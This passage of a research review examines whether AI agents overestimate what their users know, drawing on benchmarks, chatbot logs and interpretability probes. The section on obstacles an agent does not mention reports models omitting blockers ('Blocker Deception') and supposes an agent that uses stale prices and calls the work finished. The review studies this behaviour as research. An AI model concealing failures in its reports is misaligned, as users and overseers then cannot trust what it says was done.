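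These results are the most relevant to Dana, because the twins represented real people and had evidence about what those people got wrong. But the experiments tested only whether a model could answer as someone, and an agent that can't imitate Dana might still judge correctly what she knows. The twins' answers also correlated better with people's on measures of cognitive skill than on most other measures. In Tullis and Feder's terms, the twins may have had some resolution but poor calibration. A twin of Dana might correctly score lower on an accounting quiz than a twin of her accountant, but still know what depreciation means even if Dana doesn't.

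## Agents working for users: test tasks and records of real use

Some newer tests give the model a user who needs help with a task, which is closer to an agent's real work than role-play is. Records of chatbot conversations involve real users but contain much less information about what those users knew.

### Users who misunderstand their own problem

Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Words*, tested whether models notice when a request rests on a mistake. In one case, a Western home cook making Chinese hot pot wants to make the stock by dissolving sesame paste in boiling water. The cook thinks the paste is a concentrate, like miso or a bouillon cube, but it is a dipping sauce. InternLM-3, a small model, suggested adding egg yolk or starch to make the paste mix with the water. GPT-5 explained that the paste was not a soup base and that the cook needed a proper broth.

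InternLM-3 treated a request that the cook had made only because of a false belief as good evidence of what the cook wanted. An agent that reads Dana's flour orders as an informed choice makes the same sort of mistake.

The researchers built 390 such cases from existing test collections on software engineering, personal preferences, teaching and culture. A language model wrote the user's false belief, a request that followed from it, and ten steps in which the user kept acting on the belief. The researchers gave eleven models the request and the first sign of trouble, along with none, five or all ten of the steps. Each model had to explain what the user believed, describe the user, and solve the real problem. Another language model graded the answers against a checklist for each case. The table gives the percentage of checklist points that six of the models earned, averaged over the four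 subjects.

| Model | Belief, no steps | Belief, ten steps | Solution, no steps | Solution, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60 | 69 | 47 | 73 |
| Grok 4 | 55 | 68 | 45 | 72 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58 | 66 | 48 | 69 |
| Kimi K2 | 55 | 65 | 47 | 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48 | 53 | 36 | 63 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 26 | 33 | 12 | 31 |

Showing models the user's attempts raised their solution scores much more than their belief scores. Ruan and colleagues think the attempts help models because they reveal what the user believes. But the attempts also reveal the problem, because the simulated world responded according to the truth. Given several failed attempts to dissolve the paste, a model can infer that the paste is the wrong ingredient without using any information about what the cook believes.

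In a further experiment, the researchers changed only what they told the model about the user. When Gemini 3 Pro saw no steps, giving it the user's true belief and profile raised its solution score from 48 to 57, while giving it a different user's lowered the score to 38. After ten steps, the wrong user's details made almost no difference. Both changes have other possible explanations. The true belief gives a hint about what has gone wrong, and a different user's belief about another problem may simply be distracting. Still, it seems likely that a wrong note such as "Dana is comfortable with spreadsheets" would do the most damage before the agent has watched her use one.

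Ruan and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 6,522 further cases, and rewarded it for identifying the user's belief and profile as well as for solving the problem. With ten steps to read, its average solution score rose only from 52 to 56 and its belief score from 50 to 53, while its descriptions of users got slightly worse. With no steps, its solution score fell from 27 to 24. Most of that fall came from the culture cases, which the training did not cover.

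All these scores come with caveats. The instructions asked every model to explain what the user believed, so the scores don't measure whether an agent would consider this unprompted. The simulated users were also unusually stubborn, because their script told them not to change their minds quickly when something failed. And when Ruan and colleagues compared their marker with GPT-5.2, the two gave the same solution score only half the time, though they were within one point of each other in 88% of cases.

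### Private knowledge treated as shared

An agent can also misjudge common ground by acting as though its principal had information that only the agent has. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Sally-Anne* with a game called EAST, in which two copies of a model must choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. To succeed, they need to find a *Schelling point*, an option each player chooses because it expects the other to choose it.

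In one game, the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The best choice depends on what the players know about each other, which they learn from the instructions.

| Who knows the other's profession | Expected word | How often most models agreed on it |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | stitches | Less than half the time |
| Only the tailor | scalpel | About 20–30% |
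| Neither player | bicycle | At most 10–30%, and almost never without a hint |

When only the tailor knows who the other player is, the tailor should choose "scalpel", because the surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring. When neither knows, both should ignore their professions. The hint in the last row was an instruction to think about what the other player knew.

When only one player knew the other's profession, most failures came from that player, who chose a word as though the other knew as much. One model playing a tailor was told that the surgeon did not know its profession, but reasoned that "the surgeon knows I'm a tailor". When neither player knew, at least one player chose the word for its own profession in the great majority of failures. Most models failed at least 70% of these games even with the hint, so private knowledge probably caused failures in more than half of the games.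 In many other failures, the models correctly described what both players knew but still chose badly, as Gu's and Zhang's models often did.

These rates are a poor guide to current agents, because most of the 14 models were small. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest, agreed on the expected word nearly every time in the first two conditions and had trouble only in the third. But it also wrote the ten word lists, which makes its success a little suspect. Some of the expected answers are also debatable. "Stitches" is connected to both "fabric" and "scalpel", so two players who knew nothing about each other might sensibly settle on it. Rocca and colleagues have not yet tested people on the game, so nobody knows whether people would choose "bicycle".

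A related test used conversations between two people with different information. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) found that some models which could see both people's maps overestimated how well the two understood each other. The clearest case was Qwen3-VL-8B, which took a landmark's presence on both maps as evidence that the two people had understood each other, when it showed only that they could have. Dana's agent would make the same mistake if it treated the soya notice as common ground because both of them can open the inbox.

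### Asking about what an instruction leaves out

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well nine recent models find out what a client wants, using 100 software jobs adapted from the freelance marketplace Upwork, where clients had paid at least $4,000 for each. Every job began with an incomplete request. The agent could ask any number of questions of a simulated client, which had the full requirements, and then had to build the software alone. GPT-6 Astra passed every acceptance test in 67 jobs, the most of any model, and GLM-5.3 Flash did so in 39, the fewest.

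The researchers also had two of the models do the jobs without asking anything, and again with the full requirements from the start.

| Model | Jobs passed with no questions | Jobs passed after asking | Jobs passed with full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 49 | 75 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 | 39 | 71 |

Asking helped a lot, but it closed only 62% of the gap for GPT-5.6 Luna and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from questions the agents never asked. They sometimes misunderstood the answers, but only 3% to 6% of the nine models' replies were plainly wrong when Li and colleagues quizzed them about requirements the client had fully explained. For another 6% to 8% of all the requirements, a model correctly described what the client wanted but wrote code that failed the test for it. This may be another case of models stating something without using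 it, though ordinary programming errors would produce the same result.

The test's main weakness for Dana's purposes is that the simulated client always knows the answer to the agent's question. If Dana's agent asked whether the spreadsheet should look up flour prices or store them as fixed numbers, she would need an explanation before she could choose. The test measures how well agents find out what they don't know, but not whether they notice what the client doesn't know, which is where the curse of knowledge would matter.

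Li and colleagues also instructed the agents to ask about missing details, so the results don't show whether they would have asked on their own. An agent that asks only at the start will miss some things however well it asks. In the real Upwork conversations, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the exchange, and the rest later. Li and colleagues describe another test, SWE-Together, which lets a simulated user give feedback throughout the work and measures how much correction the agent needs.

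Agents that ask more questions are not always more helpful. *ClarEval* (2026) tested eleven coding agents on ambiguous instructions and penalised redundant questions, on the grounds that one precise question helps a user more than ten vague ones.

### How often chatbots check with real users

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, looked for questions and corrections in logs of real conversations with ChatGPT and Bing Chat, and compared these logs with conversations in which a person played the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled the messages, after the researchers checked its labels against their own on 30 conversations.

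| Share of that speaker's messages | AI assistant | Human assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant asks for or gives clarification | 2% | 2% |
| User asks for or gives clarification | 6% | 3% |
| User corrects the assistant or rewords a request | 23% | 7% |
| Assistant gives more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |

This study's best-known result is that language models were three times less likely than their own users to clarify things. The figure doesn't show that models clarify less than a human assistant would, because the people playing assistants also clarified in only 2% of their messages.

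The difference in follow-up questions is more convincing. Users asked 15.6 times as many as the AI assistants did, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants did. Users also had to correct or reword things far more often when talking to a model. The tasks differed between the collections, which may explain part of this. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) avoided that problem by giving models conversations between people and comparing the models' next replies with the human ones. The models' replies were 77.5% less likely to contain a *grounding act*, such as a question or a sign of having understood. However, the models it tested are now very old.

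Misunderstandings also tended to come in groups. In the ChatGPT logs, the chance that a user would have to correct or reword something rose from 12% to 30% if they had just done so. An early misunderstanding may cause later ones, or some requests may be hard to explain.

A model may fail to ask a question because its training rewarded it for answering immediately, so a missing question is not always a sign of overattribution. The last row of the table even suggests the opposite, because a model that gives people more than they asked for is not acting as though they already knew it all, although the extra material may not include what they needed.

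Shaikh and colleagues then made a test from 1,740 opening messages in the ChatGPT logs to see whether models would ask questions without being told to. They trained a model to predict from the opening message whether the user would later need to clarify, correct or build on something, and used its most confident correct predictions to decide which messages called for a question. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other models asked a suitable question in about 2% of the cases that called for one, and correctly answered without asking in 96% of the cases that didn't.

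The 2% figure probably makes the models look worse than they are. The test counts "What causes tailbone pain?" as a message that needs clarification, but a list of common causes would be a reasonable answer. Across all messages, the prediction model was also only slightly better than chance. But the test also includes messages such as "I need to remove a heart", which could come from a surgeon, a butcher or someone editing a photograph. Models that almost never ask for clarification will get these wrong too.

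Newer models may do better. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as filling routine gaps itself, asking questions "when the answer could change the outcome", and waiting for a reply before consequential decisions. This policy is close to the value-of-information rule and fails in the same way if the agent overestimates what its user knows.

### Replies above the user's level

*Speaking the Right Language* (Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how well AI replies match what real users know. It used 25,033 English conversations with Bing Copilot from June 2024, about half of which concerned programming or creative writing. GPT-4-Turbo gave each conversation three ratings on a scale from novice to expert. It rated the user's expertise from the user's messages alone and Copilot's expertise from the replies alone. It also estimated the user's expertise from the replies alone,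 to measure what level of expertise the replies seemed written for.

| Who was rated | Novice | Beginner | Intermediate | Proficient | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user, from their own messages | 64% | 13% | 17% | 5% | 2% |
| The user, from Copilot's replies | 26% | 15% | 37% | 21% | 1% |
| Copilot, from its replies | 17% | 4% | 2% | 35% | 42% |

Copilot replied at a proficient or expert level in 77% of the conversations, which is not a fault in itself. More worryingly, in 57.4% of conversations its replies implied a higher level of expertise than the user had shown, and in only 4.2% a lower one.

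Much of this imbalance comes from the labels, so it is weaker evidence of overattribution in real use than it looks. Almost two thirds of the users were novices, who can't be rated too low because novice is the lowest level. Pairing the labels in the first two rows at random would still put about 59% of users too high and 16% too low. Copilot's replies therefore fitted their users better than chance, mainly because few were pitched too low. In Tullis and Feder's terms, the replies had some resolution, but their calibration was off by almost a whole level on average.

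Even that depends on whether GPT-4-Turbo judged the users correctly. People often type very short questions into a chatbot, and Dana's accountant might look like a novice if she typed "van depreciation how many years". If GPT-4-Turbo underrated such users, replies at the right level would look like overestimates of what they knew. Three of the researchers checked the labels on 150 conversations and agreed with them at least 70% of the time, but they used only three levels because they found it very hard to tell five apart. They also saw only the conversations, so they could have underrated the same people.

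Another procedure, also based on a language model, estimated each user's satisfaction on a scale from −100 to 100. Satisfaction was higher when Copilot replied at a proficient or expert level, whatever the user's level. It fell when the user's level was higher than the reply's, and became negative once the difference reached one level. The correlation between this difference and satisfaction was −0.29 for complex tasks and −0.04 for simple ones. Palta and colleagues point out that these are only correlations. A poor reply might both look inexpert and annoy the user.

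Satisfaction is also a bad measure of whether people understood. In the experiment with Chinese speakers, listeners thought they had understood far more often than they had, and they would presumably have reported being satisfied. Many of Copilot's users may not have needed to understand the reply. A novice who asks for a program and gets one that works can be pleased without understanding it, as Dana is with her spreadsheet until the mill renames its flour.

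Novices and beginners in the study wrote more when Copilot replied at their own level, which is one hint that expert replies may not suit everyone. Perhaps they found those replies easier to follow, or the replies left them more to ask about.

This matters for developers who use satisfaction scores to train or choose models. A condescending reply annoys an expert immediately and lowers the score, but a reply that requires knowledge the user lacks may cause trouble only weeks later, after measurement has stopped.

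### Obstacles that an agent does not mention

It can be hard to know why an agent failed to tell its user something, even when the failure itself is clear. In its November 2026 announcement *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception".

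Suppose Dana's agent can't open the mill's new price list, so it fills in last year's prices and tells her the spreadsheet is ready. It may have overattributed knowledge to her, writing as though she had also seen the failed attempt, which was in its input. It may also have hidden the failure because its training rewarded reports that sounded successful. Or it may have described the finished spreadsheet without considering what she knew.

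A count of omissions isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, but this doesn't distinguish between them either, because an instruction to mention obstacles could help in all three cases.

A developer could learn more by separately asking the model whether Dana knows that the price list failed to open, as Zhang did with game characters. If the model said yes, overattribution would be the likely cause. If it said no, the developer could vary the reward for appearing successful. Deliberate concealment should become more common as that reward increases, while omissions due to inattention should not. The answer to the first question wouldn't be conclusive, because a model that was hiding something might also lie about what Dana knows.

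The same problem of diagnosis makes it hard to say how much harm overattribution does. None of these studies shows that a real user suffered a loss because an agent wrongly assumed they knew something. Ruan and colleagues used invented users whose beliefs are known exactly. Palta and colleagues studied real users but had no independent record of what those users knew or what happened to them afterwards. To link wrong assumptions to harm, researchers would have to test what people know before an agent starts working for them, record what the agent assumes, and check some weeks later whether those people can explain the emails it sent in their names and repair the spreadsheets it built.

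## Explanations of the models' errors and evidence from inside the models

Suppose Dana's agent writes to her about the oven's "carrying value" without explaining the term. This omission has at least five possible explanations. The message would look the same under each, so we need other evidence to tell which is right.

### Five explanations

When the agent estimates what Dana knows, it may make the human mistake of starting from its own knowledge and adjusting too little. If so, teaching it a new term should raise its estimate of the chance that she knows that term. If the estimate stays the same, this explanation is wrong.

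Information in the input may also leak into the output, because words in the input make related words more likely in the reply. This can happen even if the agent is right about what Dana knows. The best evidence of leakage would be an agent that correctly says Dana has not read the soya notice, still mentions soya when writing for her, and stops when someone removes the notice. Zhang's open-weight models mostly behaved like this. But leakage can't explain "carrying value" if the term appears nowhere in the input.

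A third possibility is that models imitate text written by all-knowing narrators or for informed readers. Zhang points out that fiction often translates foreign speech for the reader and reports things the characters failed to notice. Models leaked nearly as much when writing as a scene's author as when playing a character, which fits this idea. But simple leakage would produce the same result, because the hidden fact was in the input both times. Imitation could also explain why models leave terms undefined, since accountants, for example, mostly write for people who know what carrying value is. To test this, researchers could compare terms that a model knows equally well but learned from different kinds of text. If imitation is the cause, the model should explain terms it learned from beginners' guides more often than terms it learned from professional manuals.

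Training may instead reward complete, expert answers. After learning to predict text, chat models are trained further to produce highly rated replies. Li and colleagues think that models' tendency to answer correctly overrides instructions to act as a weak student, but they didn't compare the same model before and after this further training. If they are right, overattribution should grow during the training, and should shrink if the raters are beginners who have to use the answers. But the training might instead improve the agent's estimate of Dana. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* that training for high ratings leads models to form estimates of their users, because it rewards tailored replies.

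Finally, the agent may assume a default user when it knows little about the real one. Models tend to assume that a user is American, and Choi and colleagues had to correct for this in their experiments. When they asked Llama 3.1 models to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female. If the default user had taken one accounting course, the agent would overestimate what Dana knows and underestimate what her accountant knows. It would support this explanation if the agent made errors in both directions and they shrank as it learned more about each person. Overestimating everyone equally, however much the agent had read about them, would count against it.

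### Testing the human pattern on models

Of the five accounts, anchoring makes the most precise predictions, and psychologists have already tested them on people. Its most basic prediction is that estimates follow the judge's own knowledge, and the evidence from models counts against it. The difficulty ratings that Li and colleagues collected barely tracked the models' own mistakes, although the models could see the answers.

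The evidence on whether more time helps is mixed. Reasoning made little difference to most of Zhang's open-weight models but nearly stopped the leaks in Claude Sonnet 5.5. Li and colleagues ran one model, Qwen3-32B, with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised the average correlation between its ratings and students' results from 0.31 to 0.36. If the model had improved by moving away from its own experience of the questions, its ratings should have become less closely linked to its own mistakes. Instead, the AUROC for this link rose from 0.57 to 0.59. The increase is tiny, and the model made different mistakes when it reasoned, but the result doesn't support anchoring.

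Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, tested whether models could act strategically on what they and others knew, rather than just describe it. Recent models matched people at tracking others' knowledge, but even the best models failed to track their own knowledge unless they could reason in writing first. Models also tracked others' knowledge less well when they had more to keep in mind. People also do worse under strain, but this result suggests a limit on how much a model can hold in mind at once, rather than an adjustment that stops too soon.

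The length of a model's reasoning corresponds only roughly to the time a person spends thinking. A hurried person may stop partway through a mental process, but a model with reasoning switched off still runs every word through all its layers, the successive stages of its calculation, so any adjustment made within those layers is finished before the model writes anything. Switching reasoning on adds text, which the model then uses as further input. That text may include a reminder that Dana never studied accounting, but it may also repeat the fact the model should ignore. It may also be long without being about Dana at all, for example if the agent writes two thousand words on tax rules.

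A test closer to Epley's three-second limit would be to cut off the same piece of reasoning at several points, make the model answer each time, and see whether its answers move away from its own knowledge.

Neither Zhang nor Li and colleagues tested incentives, and it is hard to say what would count as an incentive for a model. Promising it $50 only adds a sentence to its input. Rewarding accurate estimates during training would have a real effect, but it would do so by changing the model's weights, which is more like teaching a person than getting them to try harder.

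They didn't test where adjustment stops either, though this would be easy. An experimenter could ask a model what percentage of bakers know what depreciation is, and in a separate conversation ask for the lowest and highest plausible figures. If the range were 20% to 60%, a model that could define the word and adjusted too little should estimate close to 60%, while one that averaged its own view with a baker's should estimate closer to 40%. One advantage of models over human subjects is that the same model can answer both questions hundreds of times with no memory of its earlier answers.

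### Reading the agent's estimate of its user

Behaviour alone often can't show whether an agent has a wrong estimate of Dana or a right one that it ignores. Some researchers have therefore looked inside models. As a model processes text, it computes numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a simple program that learns to predict something, such as the user's education, from these numbers. If the probe predicts education well for new conversations, the activations contain information about it.

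The model may still not use that information. Dana's spelling and vocabulary affect the activations whatever the model does next, and a probe can learn to detect them. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes. One way is *steering*, adding a set of numbers to the activations to make them more like, for example, those typical of an expert user.

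Some of the best-known probes of this kind, from 2024, read users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat with 94% to 98% accuracy. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, found that a program given only the text of the conversations scored 92% to 98%. It could do this because the conversations were role-played and written to reveal these attributes. Garg concludes that the probes' accuracy cannot show whether the model represents its users.

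Garg's remedy is to measure how much of the remaining gap a probe closes:

share of gap closed = (probe's score − score from wording alone) / (best possible score − score from wording alone)

Probes for whether a statement is true do well on this measure. Some were trained on statements comparing numbers and then tested on Spanish–English translations. Wording alone gave 49% accuracy, about the same as guessing, while the probes reached 97%, closing (97 − 49) / (100 − 49) = 94% of the gap to perfect accuracy. For the user attributes, wording alone left almost no gap to close.

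Holmov and colleagues improved on earlier work by using mostly natural conversations and prompts instead of staged users, and by trying to recover what the model believed about a user, whether or not the belief was true. One copy of a model read a conversation. Their method compressed that copy's activations into 128 numbers and added these to the activations of a second copy, which had not seen the conversation. They adjusted the compression until the second copy answered questions about the user as a model that had read the conversation would.

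Changing these numbers changed Llama-3.1-8B's answers in 78% of tests, compared with 21% for ordinary steering and 13% for random changes, so the numbers do affect what the model reports about its user. The changes were not very precise, though, because answers about attributes the researchers were not targeting also flipped 37% of the time. The tests mostly used multiple-choice questions about the user, which show less about how the model would write to that user.

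The same experiments showed another weakness of staged conversations. Probes trained on conversations in which users stated their attributes scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar conversations but only 0.43 on natural ones. Dana is unlikely to say that she is a spreadsheet novice, so a probe that works only when users state such things would be of little use to her agent's developer.

For Dana, the most relevant attribute is expertise. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) compared activations for sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic" with those for sentences claiming years of study. They then steered models along the difference as they answered work questions from 20 professions. Steering towards "expert" made the answers harder to read, and steering towards "novice" made them easier. The same steering moved the share of job candidates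 that Gemma-2-2B recommended hiring from 50% up to 75% or down to 25%, which makes it less likely that the difference reflects only how formal the language is.

They also found that mentioning a user's race or gender often changed the internal expertise score but rarely changed the reading level of the answers. A probe can therefore detect information that has little visible effect, at least on that task.

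A developer could use such a score to diagnose why the "carrying value" message was too technical. A high score for Dana would suggest that the agent overestimates her expertise, perhaps because of a default assumption. If the score is low, the agent is probably failing to use its estimate when it writes. The score measures general expertise, though, so it can't show whether the agent expects her to know a particular term.

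More flexible tools answer questions about activations in plain language. Choi and colleagues trained such a *decoder* and tested it on real conversations. It identified users' gender correctly 61% of the time, compared with 56% when they asked the model directly. Its answers matched the gender implied by the model's later replies more often, 73% of the time. Asking an agent what it thinks of Dana may therefore miss assumptions that affect how it treats her. Decoders that read a single middle layer were often good enough to detect such assumptions, but reliable steering required decoders that read every layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a decoder may also learn superficial links between activations and descriptions, so a convincing answer doesn't prove that the decoder read the activations correctly.

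### Keeping a person's beliefs apart from the facts

An agent also has to represent what Dana believes about particular things, separately from what is true. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for this in Mistral-7B, a small, now old model. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a jug with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk while she isn't looking. The researchers trained probes on the model's *attention heads*, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Probes on many heads could identify what was really in the jug. Most did no better than chance at identifying what Noor believed, but those on a small group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate.

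Steering towards Noor's belief alone didn't help. Steering towards her belief and away from the all-knowing view raised accuracy on false-belief stories from 33% to 66%, but lowered accuracy on stories where the character knew the truth from 95% to 85%. It looks as if a strong representation of the facts had been overriding a weaker representation of what someone else believes. But in a second model, DeepSeek-7B, accuracy rose on one kind of story and fell on the other, and the share of scenarios in which the model got both right rose only from 37% to 38%. In that model, steering may have changed which answer it preferred without improving its understanding.

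Later work partly supports this picture. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models represent the all-knowing view fairly stably, while their representations of other people's beliefs shift with irrelevant changes in wording. That might be why some of Zhang's models kept a character's secrets in one format and not in another. However, *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found many attention heads that captured the character's view in a model that handles video, although the scenes were set in a very simple grid world.

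Unlike the characters in these stories, Dana talks to the agent herself. *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (2025), a small study of Qwen3-8B, used simulated users who believed, doubted or rejected claims such as "cracking your knuckles causes arthritis". After several messages about other subjects, a probe could still identify the user's belief 82% of the time, compared with 58% from wording alone. When the researcher stopped the model from looking back at the user's original message, the probe's accuracy fell to about 39%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. The accuracy of a separate probe for whether the claim was true stayed above 80%.

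The model seems to have looked up the user's belief when needed instead of keeping track of it throughout. If larger models work the same way, Dana's agent could lose track of what she believes, but not of the facts, once her early messages drop out of its input. Steering the belief had no reliable effect on the model's replies, so this is another case in which a probe could detect information that the researcher couldn't show the model was using.

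The mechanism may also serve tasks that don't involve minds. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) mainly studied Qwen2.5-14B and found attention heads that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. These heads respond to a person's outdated belief, an outdated photograph and even tasks without ordinary language. Part of the human bias also seems not to depend on thinking about another person. The researchers leave open whether models also have a mechanism just for beliefs.

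### An experiment to separate the explanations

None of this shows whether knowing something makes a model overestimate what Dana knows. To find out, researchers would have to change what the model knows while keeping Dana and the question the same.

Researchers could invent two accounting terms, A and B, and train two copies of one model. The first copy would learn what A means and see B equally often without learning its meaning. The second would learn what B means and see A without learning its meaning. Both copies would then read the same emails from Dana, estimate the chance that she understands each term, and mark the words in her accountant's letter that she would need explained. Because each copy has seen both terms equally often, familiarity can't account for a difference between the copies' answers. Dana has no real chance of knowing either term because both are invented.

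A third copy, trained on neither meaning, would get the definitions in its input. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Effect of learning the meaning in training | Effect of a definition in the input | What else should change the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little adjustment | Higher estimate | Higher estimate | Cutting the reasoning short |
| Leakage from the input | None | Same estimate, but fewer words marked | Removing the definition |
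| Habits of training text | Depends on the intended readers | Little or none | Using beginners' guides for training |
| Reward for expert answers | Little or none | Little or none | Testing the model before that training |
| Default user | None | None | Giving more evidence about Dana |

Suppose the copy that knows A puts Dana's chance of understanding it at 45%, and the copy that doesn't know A puts it at 30%. Knowing A has added 15 points to the estimate. In the formula that Camerer and colleagues used, with 100% standing for the model's own knowledge, *w* is (45 − 30) / (100 − 30), or about 0.21. If both copies estimate 30%, the model is still wrong about Dana, but its knowledge of A isn't the reason.

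Even a clear rise would leave the cause partly open. A model that averaged its own view with Dana's would show the same rise as one that adjusted too little, and a model that had learned the pattern from people's writing might show it too. It therefore seems premature to treat Birch and Bloom's violin effect in language models as a sign of "deeper parallels in cognitive processing", as a paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests. Researchers could help to separate the first two explanations by interrupting the model's reasoning and asking for plausible ranges. Testing the third would be much harder, because they would need to train a model on text with people's misjudgements of each other removed.
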